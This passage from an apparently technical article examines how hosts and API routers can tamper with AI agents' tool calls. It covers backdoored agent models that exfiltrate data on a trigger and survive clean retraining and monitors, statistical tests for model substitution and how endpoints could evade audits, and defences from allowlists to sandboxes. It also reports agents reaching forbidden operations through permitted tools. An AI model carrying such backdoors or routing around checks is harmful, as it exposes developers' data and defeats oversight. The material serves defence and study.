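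Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested how well this works for agents. They trained small open-weight models on recordings of agents at work, some of which contained the trigger followed by a tool call that sent private information to an outside server. They then ran the models on the benchmarks τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer requests with tools, and WebArena, in which it uses websites. An attack counted as successful only if the agent sent the information to the attacker's address.

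The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models on 115 retail tasks from τ-Bench. The corrupted recordings made up 5% of the training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 33.0% | 47.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 14 billion | 41.3% | 99.7% |
| 32 billion | 52.3% | 99.7% |

The backdoored models were as good at the tasks as models trained on clean data, and better than the original models. The original 7-billion-parameter model completed only 23% of the tasks, so a customer who tried both it and the backdoored version would have preferred the backdoored one.

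Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and all WebArena tasks. In another experiment, rewarding the model for completing tasks when the trigger was absent raised its success rate from 35% to 45%, but the attack rate stayed above 99%. This makes sense because that training never penalised the harmful behaviour.

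The defences also did badly. One method looks for unusual activity along the directions in which training changed the weights. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. A host's customer couldn't use the method because it requires access to the weights.

Customers could use a program to monitor what the agent reads and does. Boisvert and colleagues tested two such monitors on models that had acquired the backdoor through a compromised training environment. On τ-Bench, the attack succeeded every time with either monitor. On WebArena, it succeeded in 92% of tasks without a monitor, 85% with one monitor, and 93% with the other.

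An attack is easier to notice if it interferes with the user's task. When the harmful action took the agent to another website instead of sending out data, the attack succeeded in 69% of WebArena tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its assigned work. An attack that made a coding agent install an extra package alongside lodash would not interfere in this way, because the build would still succeed.

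The experiments used models much smaller than the best current ones, and Boisvert and colleagues did not test a live hosting service. Their results show what a host could do but don't measure how many hosts do it. A host would have an easier job than the attackers in the study, though, because it already controls the weights and doesn't need to slip bad examples into another company's training data.

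### Why a hostile host is the hardest case

Comparing the host's record of a tool call with the agent's log would expose a change made by a router, but not one made by the host itself. If the host returns a call to install the wrong package and records that call accurately, the record and the log will match. If the host also signs its responses, the signature will be genuine, because the host that corrupted the call is the one that signed it.

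The host can also plausibly deny responsibility for a single bad tool call, because models sometimes make strange calls by chance and prompt injection can cause malicious ones. With an open-weight model, the customer can send the same request many times to another host or a local copy and compare the results. This may reveal tampering if the hidden instruction or backdoor affects that request every time. It fails if the host behaves differently once the customer starts testing, or if the backdoor was already in the published weights, because the other copies then have it too. With a proprietary model, there may be no other host to compare against.

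Proof of which program and weights the host ran would reveal a changed template or substituted weights, if the proof covers both, but not a backdoor in the published weights, since an honest host running the right files would return the same harmful call.

A hostile host is probably a smaller risk for most developers than a careless router. A large hosting company would lose its business if customers discovered it was sending malicious tool calls. The decoy studies found hundreds of real sessions on routers that almost anyone could have taken over. Developers who pick an unknown host because it is free don't have the reassurance that it has a business to lose, and their agents will run its tool calls just as they would run a large company's.

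## Testing whether an endpoint behaves like the claimed model

A customer who can't inspect a host's computers can still send it requests and compare the answers with those of the claimed model. Write *P*(*y*|*x*) for the claimed model's probability of answering prompt *x* with response *y*, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) for the endpoint's. The tester draws prompts from a known source π, such as a public set of conversations or a log of an agent's past requests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

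*H*<sub>0</sub>: π(*x*)*P*(*y*|*x*) = π(*x*)*Q*(*y*|*x*) for every *x* and *y*

*H*<sub>1</sub>: π(*x*)*P*(*y*|*x*) ≠ π(*x*)*Q*(*y*|*x*) for some *x* and *y*

The tester can wrongly flag an endpoint that matches the claimed model (a false alarm) or pass one that differs (a miss). The tester usually sets the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5% or 1%. The test's power, or its chance of catching an endpoint that differs, depends on the size of the difference and the number of responses.

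Because π appears in both hypotheses, an endpoint that misbehaves only on prompts outside π satisfies *H*<sub>0</sub>. A tester whose prompts are trivia questions learns little about how the endpoint answers a coding agent.

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if model substitution is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 endpoints substitute another model, and a test flags 80% of them, along with 5% of honest endpoints. It will flag about 16 of the 20 and 49 of the 980 honest endpoints, so about three in four alarms will be false. A customer who repeats the test every week should expect two or three false alarms a year from an honest endpoint.

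### Counting tool calls

The simplest test counts how often each endpoint calls a tool. In Moonshot's comparison of hosts for K2-0905, the official service returned tool calls for 1,274 of 4,000 requests and Groq for 1,042, or 31.85% and 26.05%. The pooled rate is 28.95%, and a two-proportion test gives

*z* = (0.3185 − 0.2605) / √(0.2895 × 0.7105 × (1/4,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 5.7

If the two services called tools equally often, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 100 million comparisons. With the same observed rates but only 100 requests to each service, *z* is about 0.9, and chance would produce such a gap more than a third of the time. A tester would need about 950 requests to each service for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

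This calculation treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, but Moonshot sent the same 4,000 requests to both services. That calls for a paired test, such as McNemar's, which uses only the requests on which the services disagreed. Groq's published *F*<sub>1</sub> implies that the official service alone called a tool in about 469 cases and Groq alone in about 237. Then

*z* = (469 − 237) / √(469 + 237) ≈ 8.7

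The paired test is stronger here because it ignores the many requests that obviously do or don't need a tool. Two runs of Moonshot's own service also disagree on about 400 requests, but these should split roughly evenly. With 100 requests, even the paired test would give a *z* of only about 1.4.

Neither test looks inside the calls, so an endpoint could pass both while installing the wrong package every time.

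### Comparing whole responses

Model Equality Testing, the method that Gao and colleagues introduced, compares the full text of the responses. It sends each prompt several times to the endpoint and to a trusted source of the claimed model, then estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E<sub>*P*,*P*</sub>[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E<sub>*Q*,*Q*</sub>[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E<sub>*P*,*Q*</sub>[*k*(*y*, *y*′)]

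Here *k* measures how similar two responses to the same prompt are, and each E is an average over pairs from the sources in its subscript. In the version that worked best, *k* counts the positions at which both responses have the same token. If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its responses resemble the trusted ones as much as the trusted ones resemble each other, and the distance is zero apart from sampling noise. To find out how large a distance noise alone could produce, the tester shuffles the responses between the two sources many times and recalculates the distance after each shuffle.

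With an average of ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermarked model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its text.) The test nearly always distinguished different models, but it detected swaps between closely related ones, such as the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, only about three-quarters of the time.

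Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the published weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and 11 did. Perplexity's endpoint for the smallest model was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together's endpoints passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication. The hosts may have changed their systems since then. The audit also showed that a customer could run such a check for less than a dollar.

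A large distance can also have a trivial cause. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran the MMD test repeatedly on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, and the test flagged the endpoint every time. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

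Their own test sends each prompt to the endpoint once and to a local copy of the model 100 times. It scores each response by how highly the local model ranked its tokens, then finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, then over many prompts these positions are spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test was usually better than MMD at detecting 4-bit copies, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral.

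A tester can adapt the MMD method to tool calls by setting *k* to 1 when two responses call the same tool and to 0 otherwise. The result is closely related to the distance that Wang and colleagues used to compare models' choice of tools.

### Fingerprints and token probabilities

The tests above can show that an endpoint differs from the claimed model but not which model it runs. Fingerprinting programs such as LLMmap, which Zhang and colleagues used in their reseller audit, are designed to identify the model. On endpoints whose models the team knew, LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% and had a false alarm rate of 4.67%.

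In the same audit, the researchers warn that passing a test doesn't certify that an endpoint serves the claimed model. One reseller's Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 percentage points lower than Google's on the AIME mathematics problems, yet its fingerprint matched the claimed model's, and Model Equality Testing found no significant difference on those same problems. That test did flag the endpoint on a set of science questions.

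*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a method that fingerprints language models by requesting random digits and coin flips. The models' answers are not truly random, and each model is biased in its own way. Across 17 models on OpenRouter, IRIS identified the correct one 68% of the time from one response and 98% of the time from 32 responses.

IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same open-weight model. The researchers attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software, so distinguishing two hosts does not prove fraud.

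Asking a model for its name works much worse. Cai and colleagues found that models' answers usually identified only their family and developer, and that answers about size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling the model that it was Llama often changed even the family name in its answers.

Some hosts return the probability of each token along with the text, which gives the tester much more information per response. The tester can compare these probabilities with those from a local copy of the model. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method and say it can reveal even quantization. But the probabilities also vary slightly with the hardware and serving program, so the tester has to allow for small differences even when the host runs the claimed model. The method also works only if the host returns the probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic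 and Amazon Bedrock returned none, and OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens.

Switching off random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to local copies of two models, all set to always pick the most likely token. The services' responses never matched the local ones exactly, probably because of small differences in calculation.

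Other tests need more cooperation from the host. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that an auditor give the host a small add-on that leaves a secret pattern in the model's reasoning summaries, which the auditor can later check for. This verifies only the summary, so a host could still use another model for the tool call.

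### When only some responses change

Detection becomes harder if the endpoint uses the claimed model for most requests. If it sends a random fraction ε of them to a substitute with output distribution *R*, then

*Q*(*y*|*x*) = (1 − ε)*P*(*y*|*x*) + ε*R*(*y*|*x*)

Cai and colleagues tried Model Equality Testing on mixtures of responses from the claimed model and an 8-bit copy of it. When the copy supplied 20% of the responses, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one that served only the claimed model.

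The number of requests needed depends on whether a single response can give the substitute away. Suppose a router alters 1% of responses at random, and a tester would recognise any altered response. The chance of meeting at least one in *m* probes is 1 − 0.99<sup>*m*</sup>, which first reaches 95% at 299 probes. If the tester would recognise only a share *q* of the altered responses, the chance is

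1 − (1 − ε*q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With ε = 1% and *q* = 50%, the tester needs 598 probes. In this favourable case, halving ε doubles the cost.

Often no single response is conclusive, because the claimed model might have written it too. The tester then has to detect a small change in how often certain responses occur. The change shrinks in proportion to ε, while sampling noise falls only with the square root of the number of requests, so halving ε quadruples the cost. The analysis behind IRIS describes both cases. Its standard test for partial substitution falls into the costlier one, with these results for 80 requests:

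| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Chance that IRIS detects it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

These figures cover the 218 of 272 model pairs that were easy enough to distinguish in a preliminary check. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, which are also the most likely substitutes. The false alarm rate averaged 1.7% but was 56% for one pair.

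All these calculations assume that the endpoint chooses at random which responses to alter. If it alters them only under a condition that the probes never meet, no number of probes will detect the changes.

### Scoring surprise with API-TAIL

Honest hosts choose their own decoding settings and default prompts, so a test that treats one configuration as the standard will flag some of these hosts. Raising the threshold until they all pass can leave the test unable to detect anything.

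*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, describes a test meant to distinguish unusual settings from partial substitution. An unusual setting tends to shift all of a host's responses a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few responses that are very unlike the claimed model's. The test needs one response per prompt and a local copy of the claimed model.

For each token in a response, the local copy gives its surprisal *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, the negative logarithm of its probability. A token the model was almost sure to write has a surprisal near zero, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprisal of 6.9. The copy also gives the mean *H*<sub>*t*</sub> and variance σ<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup> of the surprisal that the model's own choices would have had at that point. The response's score is

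*z*(*T*) = Σ (*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σ σ<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup>)

where *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The tester doesn't know the host's temperature, so the test picks the value of *T* that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that affects the whole batch.

The test then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, it simulates audits of honest endpoints under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, it finds the count that at most 5% of audits would exceed, and it uses the highest of these counts as the limit. For short responses from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 in 200, so the test flags an endpoint at 8 or more.

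The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. To measure how often the test would detect substitution, the researchers mixed real responses from substitute models into responses from the claimed model. The table shows the chance of detection for Qwen with 200 requests and replies limited to 30 or 400 tokens.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Short replies, 5% substituted | Short replies, 10% | Long replies, 5% | Long replies, 10% |
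|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 29% | 83% | 69% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 73% | 74% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 9% | 33% | 19% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 11% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

This is a large improvement on the earlier methods. With thresholds set to allow for the same legitimate configurations, the MMD and rank tests never detected 10% substitution by the main substitute models in 200 short replies. The researchers had to adapt both tests for this comparison, but the MMD test also failed in a separate check closer to its original design. An API-TAIL audit cost less than $0.16 in endpoint charges and used one GPU for two to eight minutes.

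The last row of the table shows the test's main weakness. In long replies, the test almost never detected the previous release of the same model when it came from its developer's platform, even with 25% of requests substituted and twice as many requests. It usually detected the same release from another host, so detection can depend as much on how a host serves the substitute as on which model it is.

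The test result is also weak evidence of whether an endpoint's settings are good. Endpoints that stored Qwen's weights in 4-bit form almost always passed. An endpoint that ran the claimed model but had a documented hidden system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

API-TAIL would probably miss a router that changes one word, because the score covers the whole response. Suppose a 400-token reply has an average variance of 0.5 per token. The score's denominator is then about 14, so replacing one token with a token that had a 0.1% probability adds only about half a point. The paper's experiments also used ordinary text rather than tool calls. To score a call, a tester would have to reconstruct the text the model wrote before the parser converted it, and allow for any constrained decoding.

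### Endpoints that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the endpoint treats the tester like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe a host that recognises likely test prompts and sends them to the claimed model, but sends everything else to a substitute. Such a host would pass any benchmark whose questions it recognises. It could also send fewer requests to the substitute whenever traffic looks like an audit. Some tests are easier to evade in these ways than others.

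| Test | What the endpoint returns | What the tester compares it with | What might give the test away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tool calls | Tool calls | Calls from a reference endpoint | Well-known public requests |
| Model Equality Testing | Several responses per prompt | Responses from a reference endpoint | Repeated prompts |
| Rank test | One response per prompt | 100 responses per prompt from a local copy | Little, if the prompts are ordinary |
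| Fingerprinting | Answers to chosen prompts | A library of known models' answers | Fixed or odd prompts |
| Token probabilities | A probability for each token | A local copy's probabilities | The request for probabilities |
| *API-TAIL* | One response per prompt | A local copy's probabilities | Little, if the prompts are ordinary |

The least conspicuous tests all need a local copy of the model, so they don't work for proprietary models. Customers of GPT or Claude resellers have to rely on fingerprints or comparisons with the official service. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that someone can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

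Zhu and colleagues designed their test around ordinary prompts for this reason. They allow for a host that varies the share of requests it sends to a substitute model according to the prompt and even the customer's earlier requests, but they did not try the test against a host that knew the method. Such a host might still detect the test, because a new account that sends 200 unrelated questions may stand out from one that runs a coding agent all day.

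The best test prompts are probably the agent's own requests, including their tool definitions and earlier tool results, spread over time and sent through the account the agent uses. These requests cover the cases the customer cares about. The tester should remove credentials and private files first, and must not run any tool calls that come back.

### Can a rewritten response pass as the model's own?

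Luo and colleagues claim that nobody can statistically distinguish a response that a router has tampered with from an honest one. In their attack, the router changes the tool call and has the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. They argue that the result is "a genuine sample of the model's distribution".

The paper's own experiment contradicts this. Model Equality Testing, run at the 5% level, rejected 54.2% of the runs in which the router altered the response and 90.0% of those in which it altered the request. A well-calibrated test would reject only about 5% of unaltered runs.

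The argument fails because the model wrote the new text in response to a different prompt that contained the router's draft. The text is a sample from *P*(*y*|*x*′), where *x*′ is the router's prompt, but the customer's test concerns *P*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is the customer's prompt. Luo and colleagues also say that such tests ignore the part of the response that the agent executes. That is true of a test that compares only prose, but a tester can also compare the tool's name and arguments.

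The claim is closer to the truth for a router that rarely alters responses. The test still missed 45.8% of the altered runs. If the router changed only one response in 100, 99% of the tester's sample would be genuine. A router that only swaps one plausible package for another would also change the text very little.

Rewriting the surrounding text takes an extra call to the model, which roughly doubles the tokens used on that turn. A customer with their own account at the host could look for this increase in the host's usage records. Response times are less useful, since Luo and colleagues report that 74% of the added delay fell within the normal variation of honest routers.

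### Why a failed test does not identify the bad call

A failed test means that the batch as a whole would be unlikely if the endpoint served the claimed model, but it doesn't identify which responses are wrong. Under API-TAIL's limit for short Qwen replies, an endpoint serving the claimed model can return seven responses in 200 that score above 3. If an endpoint returns twelve, it fails the test, but some of the twelve may well be genuine, and an altered response may be among the other 188.

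In the failing build example, suppose again that the claimed model installs an unneeded package in 2% of attempts, and that a router replaces a random 1% of the model's calls with one that installs such a package. Out of 10,000 attempts, the router inserts 100 of these calls, and the model makes about 198 among the remaining 9,900. Even a customer who knew both rates could say only that a call installing an unneeded package had about a one-in-three chance of coming from the router.

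The verdict also doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch, which could be anything from a new default prompt to a dishonest router. It covers only the responses in the test, which are usually not the ones the agent acted on. A router may have altered a command before the test, or may start altering commands afterward.

A failed test is a good reason to stop sending an agent's traffic to an endpoint until someone can explain the difference. But judging a particular call requires evidence tied to that call, such as the random seed the host used to generate it. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes checks that use a shared seed from the MMD and rank tests, which only compare distributions.

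## Checking a tool call before it runs

An agent can check each tool call after it arrives and before it runs. It has to decide about one call at a time, whereas statistical tests judge an endpoint from a batch of responses. The agent might check whether the call would do harm and whether the claimed model produced it.

A call can be harmful even if the model produced it, as when a README file tricks the model into installing a malicious package. Running a call that the model didn't produce may also do no damage, for example if a router replaces lodash with a library whose owner pays for placement. The checks below examine a call's content, so they address only whether it is harmful. Help Net Security says that the defences Liu and colleagues tested also inspect a call without verifying that it matches what the model produced.

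Suppose the model returned `npm install lodash`, and the router replaced "lodash" with the name of a malicious package on the same public registry.

| Check | What it examines | Would it stop the altered call? |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Argument names and types | No, the command is still a string |
| Rejecting undeclared tools | The tool's name | No, the request declared `run` |
| Allowlist of domains | Web addresses in the command | No, the package comes from the usual registry |
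| Allowlist of packages | Package names in the command | Yes, unless the malicious package is on the list |
| Anomaly screening | How unusual the call looks | Probably not, installing a package is routine |
| Review by a second model | The call, the task and recent calls | Only if the reviewer knows or suspects the package is wrong |
| Human approval | Whatever the agent displays | Only if the person notices the name |

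### Schemas and declared tools

Schema validation mainly catches serving faults such as malformed arguments. Rejecting calls to undeclared tools helps security a little more. The agent compares the tool's name with the list it sent in that request, and refuses every call if the request disabled tools. This would have stopped the forbidden calls that four routers returned to Wu and colleagues, who recommend that client programs enforce tool permissions themselves. It would also have stopped the calls that Kimi K2, running on an honest server, made to tools that were no longer available. The check adds almost no overhead and never blocks a call that the request allowed.

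The agent's own code has to check each tool call. Many developers instead write security rules in an instruction file for the model, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. The model may follow those rules, but they have no effect on a call that a router adds afterwards. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares such rules with the agent's built-in permission controls. By an automatic classifier's estimate, the built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, but judging by human labels, the true share is well below that. Permission controls match commands, file paths and domains, so they can't enforce a rule like "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains.

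### Allowlists and rules that block by default

A denylist blocks commands known to be dangerous and lets the rest run, while an allowlist blocks every command that isn't on it. An allowlist is safer against an untrusted router, because whoever controls the router chooses the command and can pick one that the denylist misses.

Liu and colleagues tested a policy gate that blocks shell commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. According to Crosley, they ran it on 1,000 harmless commands, 500 altered commands and 500 installation commands with a swapped package name. It blocked all the altered commands. It also blocked 1% of the harmless ones, all of which were downloads from unlisted mirror sites. The researchers generated these commands with scripts rather than taking them from real traffic. In another simple test, an attacker who knew about the gate got past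 it every time. An allowlist checks names, and a listed name can still lead to something unsafe. Liu and colleagues still call the gate the strongest control that users can deploy immediately, but describe it as a coarse filter for obvious risks.

The list of packages is essential because, as Xie and colleagues point out, a swapped package passes an allowlist that checks only domains. Crosley notes that Liu and colleagues say in one part of their paper that their gate checks only domains, and in another that it also checks packages. The gate's perfect score on swapped packages makes sense only if it checks packages.

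An allowlist did much worse in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, who injected 400 malicious calls into three coding tasks. Their program extracted the domains and package names from each call and let it run only if all of them were on the list. It stopped 30.8% to 44.1% of the injected calls, depending on how the router altered the response. Liu and colleagues' malicious commands were all downloads or installations, which their gate checks for, whereas 123 of Fu and colleagues' 400 calls created or edited files. The allowlist automatically passes any call that names no domain or package.

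The fixed rule stopped 34.9% of calls when the router replaced the response and 44.1% when the router added a call. The exact figures warrant some caution because the same rule applied to the same 400 calls should give similar results each time, and the paper does not explain the gap.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that combines an owner's rules with a search for known attacks. It extracts all the text in a call's arguments, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In the researchers' test, the firewall blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The attacks used documented techniques, mostly of the kinds the patterns cover, and the researchers say the firewall may miss new variants. None of the patterns covers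 package names, so the owner would have to add a rule to catch the altered installation command.

Any of these checks can also fail because of how the agent runs it. In Claude Code, the natural place for a check is a hook, a program that runs before each tool call. Crosley, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that a hook that times out doesn't block the call and that a mistyped file path silently disables the check. In either case, the call runs if the session has no approval prompts. A hook should therefore block any call it can't parse, and its owner should test it with a call it ought to block.

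### Anomaly screening

Anomaly screening scores how suspicious a call looks, using signs such as risky shell patterns or random-looking text in the arguments. Liu and colleagues built a version that flagged 89.0% of plainly altered commands but only 50.0% of swapped packages. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of the altered commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

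A false alarm rate of 6.7% is too high for the screen to block calls automatically. If a router alters one call in 1,000, the screen will raise about 67 false alarms for each altered call, and roughly one alarm in 75 will be real. Liu and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which calls to review first.

Subtle changes to code are even harder to catch. Luo and colleagues ran several detectors on the flawed code their router had inserted, allowing each detector to flag 5% of honest responses. The table shows how much of the altered code the detectors caught.

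| Detector | APPS exercises (353 cases) | Django fixes (58 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (flags text a language model finds improbable) | 30% | 9% |
| Prompt-injection classifier | 2% | 9% |
| Tool-name filter | 0% | 0% |
| Policy rules | 0% | 0% |

Flagging responses at random would have caught about 5%, so only the perplexity filter's result on the APPS exercises is clearly better than chance. The router had inserted valid, ordinary-looking code using the expected tool, which left little to detect.

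### Review by a second model

A second model can check what a call would do, as well as the names in it. Fu and colleagues gave a reviewer model a short description of the task, the most recent tool calls and the pending call. The first stage of the review was strongly biased towards blocking, and the second rechecked the blocked calls. Overriding a block required the user's confirmation.

The researchers tried four reviewers on Claude Code, with 1,200 runs for each of four ways of altering the response. The ranges below cover those four ways.

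| Check | Malicious calls stopped | Harmless calls blocked per 1,200 runs | Harmless share of all blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 30.8–44.1% | 224–292 | 29.7–43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 158–207 | 21.1–25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 74–82 | 9.0–14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 416–582 | 41.0–53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 115–159 | 14.9–20.4% |

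According to the counts in the last column, Kimi blocked a harmless call about once every two or three runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about once every 15. These counts can't be converted into false alarm rates because the paper doesn't report how many harmless calls each check examined.

Every reviewer did best when the router replaced the whole response, which left the malicious call with no explanation. They did worse when the call arrived alongside genuine work or with a rewritten explanation. Even in the best case, reviewers blocked only 64.4% of the malicious calls, so more than a third still ran.

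Part of this failure would be easy to fix. Calls that edit an existing file never triggered a review, and 49 of the 400 malicious calls did this, so even a perfect reviewer could have stopped at most 88% of the malicious calls. Adding the allowlist would probably catch few of these edits, because they seldom contain a command to install a package or contact a website.

The agents' built-in reviews stopped none of the malicious calls, in part because their review requests went through the same router. A router that can rewrite a tool call can also change a verdict from "block" to "allow", so a verdict that passes through a suspect router can't be trusted. The four reviewers in the table connected directly to the model developers' official endpoints. Fu and colleagues didn't test the same reviewer over both routes, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the route.

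A reviewer therefore needs its own account and a connection that avoids the router. Developers who use a router because they can't reach the model's developer directly could instead run a small reviewer on their own computer. The reviewer should get the task description from the agent, since the router may have rewritten the explanation that came with the tool call.

### Human approval

A person who knows the goal can reject a call that no general rule would forbid. Crosley calls the approval prompt one of the few things that can stop a rewritten call, and advises people never to skip it when they run an agent through a router they do not control.

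Fu and colleagues did not include approval in their experiment, so how well it works against a router is unknown. The package example suggests it has limits. A developer who asks an agent to fix a build expects it to install something, and could easily miss a package name with two letters swapped. The approval prompt should at least show the exact command, because the router may have written any summary that comes with it. The firewall by Yuan and colleagues shows the reviewer the tool's name, its full arguments and the reason for the warning, and pauses the agent for up to five minutes while it waits for a decision. It sends only high-risk calls to a person, so reviewers have fewer prompts to read.

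*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on tasks that contained planted attacks, such as misleading instructions and malicious files. Replacing approval prompts with automatic approval raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%, but it also helped the agents complete more of their legitimate work. The attacks did not come through a router, and the comparison does not measure how well people judge the calls they see.

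Defaults have also moved away from asking users to approve tool calls. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unofficial manual checked that November, interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. In tests by Fu and colleagues, auto mode was one of the settings that blocked none of the injected calls. Developers who use a router should check which mode their agent starts in.

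### Why content cannot establish origin

A check on content is a function *f*(*q*, *h*, *c*) of the request *q*, the conversation so far *h*, and the call *c*. Suppose a router replaces the model's real answer with a call *c* that the model could have returned. All three inputs are the same whether *c* comes from the router or the model, so the check can't block the router's call without also blocking the same call from the model.

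Luo and colleagues conclude from similar reasoning that inspecting content can't close the gap that routers create. Liu and colleagues say that no current control on the user's side can prove that a router left the provider's response unchanged. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper on cryptographic defences, calls this a structural problem that detection alone cannot solve.

The argument shows that content can't prove where a call came from, but content can still be evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the router wrote a given call are

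P(router|*c*) / P(model|*c*) = [P(router) / P(model)] × [P(*c*|router) / P(*c*|model)]

Suppose a router rewrites one call in 1,000. If a command to download and run an unknown script is 10,000 times as likely to appear among the router's calls as among the model's, the odds are about ten to one that the router wrote it. If a plausible package is only twice as likely to appear among the router's calls, the odds are about 500 to one that the model chose it. A call's content is therefore much better evidence of a crude attack than of a careful one.

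Defences against prompt injection can fail against a router because they don't check where a tool call came from. Luo and colleagues tested several on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6. Without a defence, the router's attack succeeded in 74.6% of cases. Two common measures, marking off untrusted text and repeating the user's instructions, reduced this to about 52%. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data the agent reads from changing the model's plan, reduced it to 14.5%. In this test, though, the plan itself came through the router, and when the researchers adapted the router to CaMeL, the rate rose to 50.1%. The agent also completed only 37.9% of its users' tasks with CaMeL, and none of the travel tasks, compared with 87.2% of all tasks when there was no attack or defence.

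Proving where a tool call came from requires something a router can't forge, such as a cryptographic signature from the model's host. The call's content would still need checking, because a model that follows instructions in a malicious README returns a harmful call whose origin is genuine.

### Limiting what any call can do

An agent's owner can restrict what any tool call is able to do, rather than try to recognise every bad one. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) argues for this in a related setting, where tools decode messages hidden in images. It treats all output from such tools as untrusted and prevents it from triggering critical actions, because a detector would have to recognise every present and future way of hiding a message. The same reasoning applies to tool calls, since a limit on the agent's access works whether a bad call comes from a router, a hostile host, prompt injection or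 chance.

A sandbox is the usual way to impose such limits. In the lodash example, the malicious package might still install, but the sandbox could keep its code from reading the developer's cloud credentials.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, two restrictions of this kind prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but they also greatly reduced the amount of useful work completed.

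| Setting | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in useful work (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 |

The same restriction often blocks both harmful and legitimate work. An agent with no network access can't send stolen files to an attacker or download a package such as lodash. A reasonable compromise is to let it reach only an internal server that holds approved packages. In the same tests, command allowlists and denylists both reduced attacks. Allowlists slightly reduced the amount of useful work done, and denylists slightly increased it. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents could sometimes perform a forbidden operation through a different tool or command that the rules allowed, so owners should test the operation they want to prevent as well as the command they have blocked.

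Settings with the same name can offer very different protection. Claude Code's planning mode instructed the model not to change anything, but Fu and colleagues' router added a call that made changes. Codex has a read-only setting that its sandbox enforces, so a command that tried to write a file should fail regardless of where it came from. Many protections are also off by default. Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 implementations of ten security mechanisms across 40 coding agents, and about half were opt-in.

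Credentials with narrow permissions limit the damage if a tool call escapes the sandbox or the agent has to work outside one. An agent that repairs one project needs access only to that project. Narrow permissions also limit what a router can do with a stolen key. A router reads the request before any check on the response can begin, so it can copy a key and still return an unaltered tool call. Crosley advises keeping credentials out of the conversation where possible and replacing any that passed through a router the user no longer trusts.

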